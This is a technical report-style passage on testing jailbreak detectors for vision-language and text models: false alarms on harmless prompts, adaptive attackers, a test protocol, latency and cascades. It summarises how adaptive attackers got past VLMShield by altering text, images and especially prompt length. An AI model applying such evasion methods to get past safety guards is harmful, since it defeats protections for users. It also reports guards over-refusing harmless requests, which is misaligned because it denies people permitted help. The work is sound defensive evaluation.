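Several benchmarks supply harmless prompts for that test. *MOSSBench* (2024) measures how often VLMs refuse safe requests because something in the image seems alarming. *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025) describes it as 300 image-text pairs in three groups: exaggerated risk, negated harm and counterintuitive interpretation. A toy pistol at a children's party would be an exaggerated risk, and a request to help someone stop smoking would be negated harm.

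The same paper describes MSSBench, which tests whether a detector can judge if a request is safe given what the image shows. Half of its 1,820 request-image pairs are safe and half are unsafe, so a detector that blocks everything or nothing scores 50%. A detector that passes everything gets a perfect score on MOSSBench, so testers should always use MOSSBench together with a set of attacks.

Both benchmarks were designed for models that answer prompts, but a tester can equally run a detector on them and count the flags. 

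Wang and colleagues' Omni-UBench tests the effect of wording more directly. The researchers randomly paired common phrases from image attacks, such as instructions to list the steps of the activity shown, with harmless pictures from MME, a general test of image understanding. Nothing in the image, the text or the combination is harmful, so every flag is a false alarm. In another test, they replaced the images in unsafe prompts with blank ones of the same size. A guard that still flags these prompts is responding to something other than harmful content in the image.

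The table shows eight of the fifteen models, in order of how many MM-SafetyBench attacks they caught:

| Guard | MM-SafetyBench attacks caught | Ordinary MME questions flagged | Harmless images with attack wording flagged | Blank images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiGuard | 100% | 0% | 84% | 79% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, fine-tuned | 100% | 0% | 83% | 25% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 93% | 21% | 74% | 0% |
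| Qwen3-Omni-30B, fine-tuned | 92% | 0% | 47% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 2% | 37% | 0% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 70% | 1% | 25% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, prompted | 65% | 12% | 25% | 19% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 35% | 3% | 3% | 0% |

MultiGuard, a small classifier on a larger model's internal representations, caught every MM-SafetyBench attack and flagged no ordinary MME questions, so it would look perfect in a conventional evaluation. But it also flagged 84% of the prompts that used an attack's wording to ask about a harmless picture, and most of the blank images. An overly strict threshold would have caused false alarms on the ordinary questions too, so much of MultiGuard's apparent accuracy must come from recognising the wording.

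In these eight rows, the guards that caught more attacks also tended to flag more harmless prompts with similar wording. The pattern is weaker across all fifteen models, but it is a reason to distrust a high catch rate on MM-SafetyBench by itself. OmniGuard-7B rarely flagged the harmless prompts, and it missed nearly two thirds of the attacks.

Fine-tuning can improve a detector's usual scores while increasing its false alarms on other prompts. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni-30B as a guard, it caught more attacks and stopped flagging ordinary image questions. But its false alarms rose from 25% to 47% on harmless prompts containing attack wording, and from 19% to 49% on blank images.

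Text detectors show the same weakness. The *PGuard* paper reports over-refusal rates on XSTest and OR-Bench, two collections of harmless text requests that sound dangerous. With Qwen3.5-9B, the running-average version of PGuard flagged 14.49% of XSTest and 12.77% of OR-Bench, compared with 0.37% of ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The external guard WildGuard flagged 1.07% of XSTest and 8.64% of OR-Bench, while YuFeng-XGuard flagged 7.65% of XSTest and 0.30% of OR-Bench. A tester who used only one of these collections could easily pick the wrong guard.

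### False alarms on ordinary image prompts

Most users rarely ask anything that looks dangerous, so a tester also needs a large sample of unremarkable prompts. *PGuard* reports the share of prompts that four detectors flagged in three benign image collections:

| Detector | ShareGPT4V | LLaVA-Instruct | MMStar | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGuard, running averages (Qwen3.5-9B) | 0.26% | 0.06% | 0.00% | 0.11% |
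| HiddenDetect (LLaVA-1.6-7B) | 1.20% | 0.21% | 0.00% | 0.47% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 0.74% | 0.01% | 0.67% | 0.47% |
| LlavaGuard (7B) | 1.19% | 1.11% | 0.67% | 0.99% |

These rates are far below VLMShield's 3.67% on MM-Vet, but the prompts are different, so they don't show which detector is better. The simplest version of PGuard averaged 0.60%, a higher rate than HiddenDetect's or Llama Guard 4's.

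The developers overstate the case by calling this real-world traffic. ShareGPT4V consists of detailed image captions, LLaVA-Instruct of questions and answers that a language model wrote about photographs, and MMStar of benchmark questions. All the MMStar rates are multiples of 1/300, which suggests a sample of 300 prompts. If so, PGuard's 0.00% is consistent with a true rate of up to 1.2%.

PGuard flagged text from WildChat's real conversations at about 19 times the rate for text from Alpaca. Real users' images could likewise produce more false alarms than the images in these three collections, since people upload blurry receipts, screenshots of arguments and photographs of rashes.

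### Attackers who know the detector

A fixed collection of attacks cannot show what happens when someone studies a detector and tries to get past it. Qi and colleagues tested VLMShield against attackers with full knowledge of its design and threshold, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the protected model. The last column of the table is the miss rate multiplied by the share of missed prompts that drew a harmful answer. The highest values in the two columns often came from different settings:

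| What the attackers changed | Highest miss rate | Highest share that passed and worked |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.47% | 1.41% |
| Image, one method | 5.04% | 1.37% |
| Image, two methods | 5.63% | 1.83% |
| Text and image | 6.02% | 2.06% |
| Length of the text | 8.73% | 3.82% |

The highest product in the paper's results is 3.82%. Its introduction gives the maximum as 1.41%, which applies only to text changes of the first kind.

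A builder should plan with the miss rate as well as the product, because the product depends on the protected model. Only 43.8% of the longest prompts that got through drew harmful answers, which the researchers attribute to the irrelevant material confusing the model. A newer model that handles long prompts better might give harmful answers to more of them. The product was still rising at the greatest length tested, so it could exceed 3.82% for longer prompts.

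Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 3.82% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but the calculation shows why a service should limit or suspend accounts with many blocked prompts. Tests of single prompts don't measure the effect of this protection.

VLMShield's developers produced these figures, and they chose which attack methods to test and how hard to try. Fomin cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attackers bypassed twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and injected instructions. A low miss rate against a fixed list of methods is therefore a lower bound on an attacker's success, since other methods may work better.

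### A test protocol

The order of the steps matters because each one can make the next misleading if a tester skips it.

1. Write down what counts as malicious, including how to label cases like the toadstool question, and choose the tolerable false positive rate. Do this before looking at any scores.

2. Collect benign and malicious prompts from several sources each, in similar formats. If the attacks include pictures of typed words, the benign prompts should include menus, signs and slides. Record the method and the original request behind every attack, and keep all versions of a request on the same side of the split.

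3. Train a simple classifier to guess which source each prompt came from. If it succeeds, as it did in Fomin's study, ordinary held-out scores are weak evidence.

4. Leave out one source at a time, retrain and test on the missing source. Group collections that share an attack method and leave them out together. Report every result separately, because an average can hide a source on which the detector fails.

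5. Train the final version, set its threshold on benign traffic from the service and change nothing afterwards.

6. Count false alarms on fresh traffic, on harmless prompts from unfamiliar fields such as medicine, and on harmless prompts that look dangerous. Include attack wording with innocent pictures, and blank images with innocent text. Keep these counts separate, since a rate of 10% on MOSSBench may be acceptable where 10% on ordinary traffic is not.

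7. Measure the miss rate for each kind of attack, including at least one method absent from training and some pairs in which only the combination of image and text is harmful. Where the detector fails, add a few examples to the training data, then repeat steps 5 to 7 with new test prompts.

8. Give people who did not build the detector full access to it and a fixed amount of time to get past it. Report the miss rate, the share of missed prompts that drew harmful answers, and the protected model that gave them.

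9. Publish the number of prompts behind every percentage, with a 95% interval. For attacks, count the original requests as well as the prompts.

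## Measuring and reducing the delay

An accurate detector can still be too slow to use. VLMShield takes 0.34 seconds per prompt. Few people would notice that delay before an eight-second answer, but it nearly doubles the wait for a one-sentence reply. The delay users experience also depends on the protected model, the amount of traffic and how the operator connects the detector to the model.

### What to time

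Detection time is how long the detector takes to judge a prompt, and generation time is how long the protected model takes to write its whole answer. Most chat services show an answer while the model is still writing it, so users mainly notice the time to first token and the time per output token, which determines how fast the text appears. Operators also care about throughput (the tokens or answers their hardware produces per second) and memory. A GPU stores intermediate results for every answer in progress, so a detector that shares the GPU leaves memory for fewer answers at once.

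A timing is hard to interpret without knowing the GPU, the lengths of the prompt and the answer, and the batch size, which is the number of prompts that the GPU processes together. If a GPU takes 3.4 seconds to process a batch of ten prompts, the average is 0.34 seconds per prompt, but each user waits 3.4 seconds. Qi and colleagues calculated VLMShield's time by dividing the total processing time by the number of prompts. If they ran one prompt at a time, the wait is also 0.34 seconds. They report that the protected models could write up to 512 tokens per answer, but they don't name the GPU or the batch size in their description of the tests.

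Average delay also doesn't show how long the slowest prompts take. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a detector for text prompts with the same general design as VLMShield, an embedding model followed by a small classifier. On a T4, an older data-centre GPU, with one prompt at a time, the embedding took 35 milliseconds and the logistic regression classifier added less than 3. The researchers then timed the whole process on 100 prompts, including data conversion and other overheads. The median was 41 milliseconds and the mean 53, but the 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of prompts finish, was 326. With only 100 prompts, that last figure depends on the one or two slowest. If it held for a service with a million prompts a day, about 10,000 of them would take about eight times the median or longer.

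Tests on an idle machine leave out queues. A detector that handles one prompt at a time and needs 0.34 seconds for each can judge at most 2.9 prompts per second. If prompts arrive at random, and the detector is busy for a share ρ of the time, the average wait before it even starts on a prompt is:

t_queue = ρ × t_det / (2 × (1 − ρ))

With two prompts per second, the detector is busy 68% of the time and each prompt waits an average of 0.36 seconds in the queue, so the total delay is 0.70 seconds instead of the 0.34 seconds it would be without a queue. With 2.6 prompts per second, the average wait rises to 1.3 seconds. An operator should therefore time the detector at the busiest traffic it will face, and add a second copy or process prompts in batches if the wait is too long.

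### VLMShield's timings

Qi and colleagues timed seven defences in front of two models. LLaVA-1.5-13B took an average of 8.02 seconds to generate an answer, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B took 3.86 seconds. A defence's relative overhead is its detection time divided by the model's generation time.

| Defence | Seconds, LLaVA | Relative overhead | Seconds, Qwen | Relative overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLMShield | 0.34 | 4.2% | 0.34 | 8.8% |
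| CIDER | 1.42 | 18% | 1.42 | 37% |
| ASTRA | 2.07 | 26% | 1.62 | 42% |
| VLMGuard (2024) | 2.33 | 29% | 1.95 | 51% |
| ECSO | 2.52 | 31% | 1.83 | 47% |
| MirrorCheck | 3.19 | 40% | 3.19 | 83% |
| JailGuard | 291.48 | 3,634% | 208.05 | 5,390% |

VLMShield was at least four times as fast as any of the others, but some of the other figures are hard to explain. JailGuard took 291 seconds. It has the model answer eight altered copies of each prompt, which should take LLaVA about 64 seconds. The researchers may have used more copies than the default, or their implementation may have been slow in some other way. Even 64 seconds would be too slow for a live chat. MirrorCheck took 3.19 seconds here and about 15 in its developers' own tests. Without knowing the hardware, we can't tell whether a faster machine or a different implementation made the difference.

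The times for the two methods that use the model's hidden states, VLMGuard and ASTRA, also look high. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* reports that, on consumer RTX 4090 GPUs, its nearest-neighbour detector added 0.026 seconds to LLaVA-1.6-7B's processing of a prompt and its Mahalanobis version added 0.036 seconds. The two seconds in the table may include a separate pass through the protected model just for the detector, which better integration would avoid, so they are weak evidence that internal detectors are slow.

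VLMShield could probably be faster too. Marchiori and colleagues' similar detector for robot commands took about 0.08 seconds on an older consumer graphics card. Because VLMShield encodes the image and the text separately, an operator could encode an uploaded image while the user is still typing. Once the user submits the prompt, the operator would only need to encode the text and run the tiny classifier.

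### Why a percentage is not enough

Generation time grows with the length of the answer, while the detector has finished before the answer begins. If LLaVA spent its 8.02 seconds writing 512 tokens, each token took about 16 milliseconds. This table uses that rate and ignores the time the model needs to read the prompt:

| Length of the answer | Without the detector | With the detector | Increase |
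|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.39 s | 0.73 s | 87% |
| 100 tokens | 1.57 s | 1.91 s | 22% |
| 512 tokens | 8.02 s | 8.36 s | 4.2% |

A customer who asks the bakery whether the loaf in a photo is rye will get an answer of about 25 tokens. VLMShield's 4.2% delay applies to answers of several paragraphs, so a builder whose users ask short questions should expect a much higher percentage.

The percentage understates the delay if the service displays text as the model writes it, because a detector that runs first adds its whole detection time to the time to first token. In the RTX 4090 test, LLaVA-1.6-7B took 0.64 seconds to process the prompt, which is roughly when the first token would appear. Another 0.34 seconds for detection would raise that by 53%, regardless of the answer's length.

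Researchers also divide the delay by different times when they calculate percentage overhead. The nearest-neighbour detector's delay was 4.0% of the time needed to process the prompt, while VLMShield's was 4.2% of the time LLaVA needed to write an answer. The percentages are almost the same, but VLMShield's delay was 13 times as long (0.34 seconds compared with 0.026), although the tests used different machines.

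A percentage can even fall while the delay grows. Zhang, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting*, timed one defence in front of five models on a machine with A100 GPUs:

| Protected model | Without the defence | With it | Added time | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.74 s | 0.87 s | 0.13 s | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.96 s | 1.11 s | 0.15 s | 15.6% |
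| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.34 s | 1.52 s | 0.18 s | 13.4% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 2.11 s | 2.34 s | 0.23 s | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 2.86 s | 3.13 s | 0.27 s | 9.4% |

The overhead fell from 17.6% on the fastest model to 9.4% on the slowest, even though the added time doubled from 0.13 to 0.27 seconds. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to the detector's nearly constant running time, which is a smaller share of a longer total, but the increase in added time makes this only a partial explanation.

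The defence scores each prompt with a small classifier on CLIP embeddings. It lets the model answer low-scoring prompts normally, refuses high-scoring ones, and adds examples of safe behaviour to those in between. These examples give the protected model more to read, which takes longer on a slower model. This probably accounts for most of the growth in delay. A pure detector that added a constant 0.13 seconds would have had an overhead of about 4.5% with the largest model. The delay must also depend on how many of the timed prompts got an in-between score, but the researchers don't report that share.

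A detector's percentage overhead also rises as models get faster. VLMShield's overhead roughly doubled between LLaVA and Qwen, with no change to the detector, because Qwen took half as long to answer. Seconds measured on the same machine are therefore a better basis for comparing detectors, and a percentage is useful only when calculated for a particular service's model and typical answer length.

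### When blocking prompts saves time

The totals that Qi and colleagues report, such as 8.36 seconds for VLMShield with LLaVA, assume that the model answers every prompt. In practice, the model never runs on prompts that the detector blocks. If the detector blocks a share q of all prompts, every prompt costs t_det and only a share 1 − q also costs t_gen, so the mean time per prompt is:

mean time = t_det + (1 − q) × t_gen

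Without a detector, the mean is t_gen. The two are equal when q × t_gen = t_det, so the break-even share is:

q = t_det / t_gen

A detector breaks even on time when the share of prompts it blocks equals its relative overhead, because blocked prompts need no generation. VLMShield breaks even if it blocks 4.2% of the prompts to LLaVA or 8.8% of those to Qwen. MirrorCheck would have to block 83% of the prompts to Qwen. JailGuard can never break even, because its detection time is longer than the generation time.

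The formula assumes that a blocked prompt would otherwise have received an answer of average length. But the protected model refuses many malicious prompts by itself, and a refusal is usually short. If t_blocked is the average time the model would have spent on the prompts that the detector blocks, the break-even share becomes:

q = t_det / t_blocked

At 16 milliseconds per token, a 40-token refusal takes about 0.63 seconds. If LLaVA would have refused every prompt that VLMShield blocks, VLMShield would have to block 54% of all prompts to save as much time as it adds. If LLaVA would have refused half of the blocked prompts and answered the other half at full length, the required share would be about 8%. The share would also be lower for a model that reasons at length before refusing.

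Few services receive that many malicious prompts. If 0.1% of prompts are malicious, a detector that catches 98% of attacks and has VLMShield's false positive rate on MM-Vet, 3.67%, blocks about 3.8% of all prompts. That is close to the 4.2% break-even share, but nearly all of the time saved comes from refusing harmless prompts. With VLMShield's false positive rate on MMBench, 0.16%, the detector would block about 0.3% of prompts, and the mean time would be 8.34 seconds, compared with 8.36 seconds for a prompt that is not blocked. Saving time is therefore a poor reason to install a detector unless a service faces large automated attacks.

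The calculation also treats a second of the detector's time as equal to a second of the model's. To compare costs instead, an operator can multiply each time by the hourly price of the hardware used. If VLMShield ran on a machine with a quarter of the hourly price of LLaVA's, it would cover its cost by blocking about 1% of prompts. Users whose prompts pass would still wait 0.34 seconds longer.

### Running the detector and the model at the same time

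An operator can avoid most of that wait by sending each prompt to the detector and the protected model at the same time. The model starts answering immediately, but the system holds the text back until the detector returns its result. If the prompt passes, the user sees everything written so far. If not, the system cancels and deletes the answer.

The first text then appears after whichever takes longer, the detector or the model's first token. Suppose a model begins its answer after 0.6 seconds and finishes after 8:

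| Detection time | First text, detector first | First text, both at once | Whole answer, detector first | Whole answer, both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 s | 0.94 s | 0.6 s | 8.34 s | 8 s |
| 2 s | 2.6 s | 2 s | 10 s | 8 s |
| 13 s | 13.6 s | 13 s | 21 s | 13 s |

VLMShield would add no delay. The second row roughly fits a small guard model that writes out its reasoning first, and the user would still get the complete answer as early as without a detector. Only the slowest guards, such as a large general model that generates reasoning before its verdict, would delay the complete answer. These delays are calculated, not measured, and assume that the detector and the vision-language model run on separate hardware, since on a shared GPU each would slow the other down.

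The model wastes up to t_det seconds on every prompt that the detector later blocks, so the average waste per prompt is at most q × t_det. If the detector blocks 4% of prompts and takes 0.34 seconds, that is about 0.014 seconds. Blocking still saves most of the time the model would have spent on those prompts, provided the server can stop an answer partway through.

This arrangement is unsuitable for some systems. The operator has to keep tools such as email switched off until the detector returns its result, just as they have to be off for JailGuard's altered copies. If the model is rented, the provider receives every malicious prompt, and the customer may have to pay for the cancelled answers.

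Holding back text can also give an output monitor, such as PGuard, time to check it. *PGuard* reports that, of the unsafe answers the monitor detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text and 92.3% within the first fifth. In a 512-token answer, the first tenth is about 51 tokens, or 0.8 seconds at LLaVA's speed. A system that kept the latest second or so of text hidden could therefore stop most of these answers before the user saw anything harmful. The percentages exclude unsafe answers that PGuard missed.

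### What a guard costs on a busy server

On a server with many users, a detector's main drawback may be lost capacity rather than delay. *PGuard* reports the most careful measurements of this. Its developers ran three models on L20Z GPUs with eight requests in progress at a time, prompts of 2,048 to 8,192 tokens and answers of 512 tokens. They paired each run with PGuard with a run of the same model without it on the same machine, and alternated which came first over four rounds so that a warm GPU or a busy network would affect both equally.

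In the worst case, PGuard increased the time to first token by 3.56% and the time per output token by 3.07%, and reduced throughput by 2.89%. Most of the figures were below 2.5%. In one setting, throughput was 0.88% higher with PGuard than without it. Extra work cannot make a model faster, so differences of about one percentage point are probably noise.

Getting the throughput loss this low took a lot of engineering. The first working version with running averages lowered throughput by 4.6 to 5.3%, and the final one by 1.5 to 2.0%. Part of the gain came from calculating risk scores once every few tokens instead of at every token. For the version with a recurrent network, the biggest improvement was to copy the scores from the GPU to the main processor without making the GPU wait for the copy to finish. This cut the throughput loss from between 2.9 and 4.1% to between 1.2 and 1.8%, so the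 waiting had caused more than half of the loss. The builder of an external detector should look for similar avoidable delays, for instance in loading and resizing images, before replacing the encoder with a smaller and less accurate one.

PGuard's weights take up at most 0.41 GiB per GPU, but the version with running averages needs up to 2.7 GiB more as temporary workspace. When the developers tested the larger versions of PGuard, they reserved 80% of memory for the model instead of 90%, and they did the same for the unguarded model. The comparison therefore isolates the delay from PGuard's computation, but it leaves out any capacity that an unguarded model would gain from the extra memory. This effect is probably small with only eight requests at a time, but it would matter more on a server at its limit.

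A separate guard model uses much more computing. When the developers ran guards on a fully loaded GPU, adding a second large model raised total computing to as much as 2.7 times that of the protected model alone, compared with 1.02 times for PGuard on image prompts. At the upper end, the guard itself used 1.7 times as much computing as the model it protected. The external guards in these tests judged answers as well as prompts. A guard that reads only the prompt and replies with a single token should use considerably less computing, because it skips nearly all of the decoding. It still has to process every image and every word a second time, and its weights take up memory, about 24 GB for a guard with 12 billion parameters at the usual precision.

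### Sending only the doubtful prompts to a costly detector

Most prompts are easy to classify, so an operator can put a cheap detector in front and send only the doubtful cases to an expensive one. If the first detector takes t₁ seconds, the second takes t₂, and a share e of prompts goes on to the second, then:

mean detection time = t₁ + e × t₂

If VLMShield judges every prompt and sends 5% to a reasoning guard that takes 3.3 seconds, the mean detection time is about 0.5 seconds, compared with 3.3 if the guard judged everything. But the prompts sent to the guard take 3.64 seconds in total, and they determine the 99th percentile whenever they make up more than 1% of all prompts. A faster guard such as PolicyShiftGuard, which takes 0.16 seconds, would delay these prompts much less.

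The usual rule is to forward a prompt when the first score falls in a middle band. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) applies it inside a single classifier, which first evaluates a cheap linear formula and adds more expensive terms only if the resulting probability p satisfies:

τ < p < 1 − τ

With τ = 0.2, prompts with a probability between 20% and 80% go on to the next stage. That classifier reads the hidden states of text models, but the rule works for any detector that produces a probability. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes two external guards, a 0.8-billion-parameter model for every prompt and a 4-billion-parameter model for borderline cases. A symmetrical band is rarely the best choice in live traffic, where even a prompt that scores 80% may be almost certainly harmless. A more practical method is to set the lower limit from benign traffic, for example so that 2% of ordinary prompts go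 to the second stage, and the upper limit by how many false alarms the service can accept without a second check.

In *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured a three-stage cascade for text prompts. It first checks for fixed text patterns, then uses a classifier that counts words and character sequences and runs on an ordinary processor, and finally uses a neural network with 130 million parameters on a GPU. On held-out prompts from the training sources, the classifier settled 80% of cases with almost no loss of accuracy. The whole cascade cost as little as a fifth of what it would cost to run the GPU model on every prompt.

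It did much worse on attacks from five sources that were absent from training. Without the GPU stage, the cascade had an F1 of 0.435, and adding that stage raised it only to 0.573. A cascade can catch no more than its first stage blocks or forwards:

share of attacks caught = b + m × r₂

Here b is the share of attacks that the first stage blocks, m is the share it forwards, and r₂ is the share of forwarded attacks that the second stage catches. If the first stage blocks half of the attacks, forwards 20% and passes the remaining 30% as safe, the two stages together can catch at most 70% of attacks.

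Majhi and colleagues report that 72% of the unfamiliar attacks received confident benign scores and never reached the GPU stage. That can't be right for the cascade with an F1 of 0.573. If 72% of attacks had skipped the GPU stage, the cascade could have caught at most 28%, and its F1 could not have exceeded 0.44. The test prompts were 97% malicious, so an F1 of 0.573 means that the cascade caught about 40% of the attacks. The 72% fits the miss rate without the GPU stage, or it may come from another version of the cascade. Either way, about 60% of the unfamiliar attacks got through, and most of those must have received confident benign scores from the first stage.

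This happens because the first stage gives almost no weight to words that were missing from its training data, so an attack in unfamiliar vocabulary gets a benign score rather than an uncertain one. VLMShield uses embeddings, which depend less on exact words, but it could also give a confidently benign score to an attack unlike its training data. Before adding a second stage, a builder should count how many of the unfamiliar attacks that the first stage misses fall within the middle band. If few do, a better second stage will make little difference.

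One remedy is to forward prompts that look unusual to the second guard, along with those that have middling scores. JailDAM's false positive rate of about 27% is far too high for blocking prompts, but if its flags only sent prompts to a fast second guard, users whose prompts were wrongly flagged would wait just a fraction of a second longer. The second guard would have to handle about a quarter of the traffic, so this only makes sense if it needs little compute.

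In *PGuard*'s two-stage test on answers, only 0.215% of the answers to ordinary instructions from Alpaca went to the second guard, YuFeng-XGuard. At 3.3 seconds per review, this guard would add an average of 0.007 seconds per answer.

In the developers' test with jailbreaks, adding the second stage caused no additional attacks to be missed, but judging by the percentages, the test contained only 62 harmful prompts and answers. PGuard, YuFeng-XGuard when it judged everything, and the cascade each caught 59. Since the cascade catches only what both detectors flag, the two must have missed the same three. The test is too small to show whether that would hold for other attacks, and a cascade of detectors with different weaknesses would miss more.

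The 0.215% is also a low estimate for a live service, because Alpaca consists of tidy instructions. A version of PGuard with a smaller model flagged 5.16% of answers from WildChat's real conversations, 24 times as much. *PGuard* cites a system from Google DeepMind that forwards less than a tenth of its traffic. An operator should measure the share on the service's own prompts before deciding how much hardware the second stage needs.
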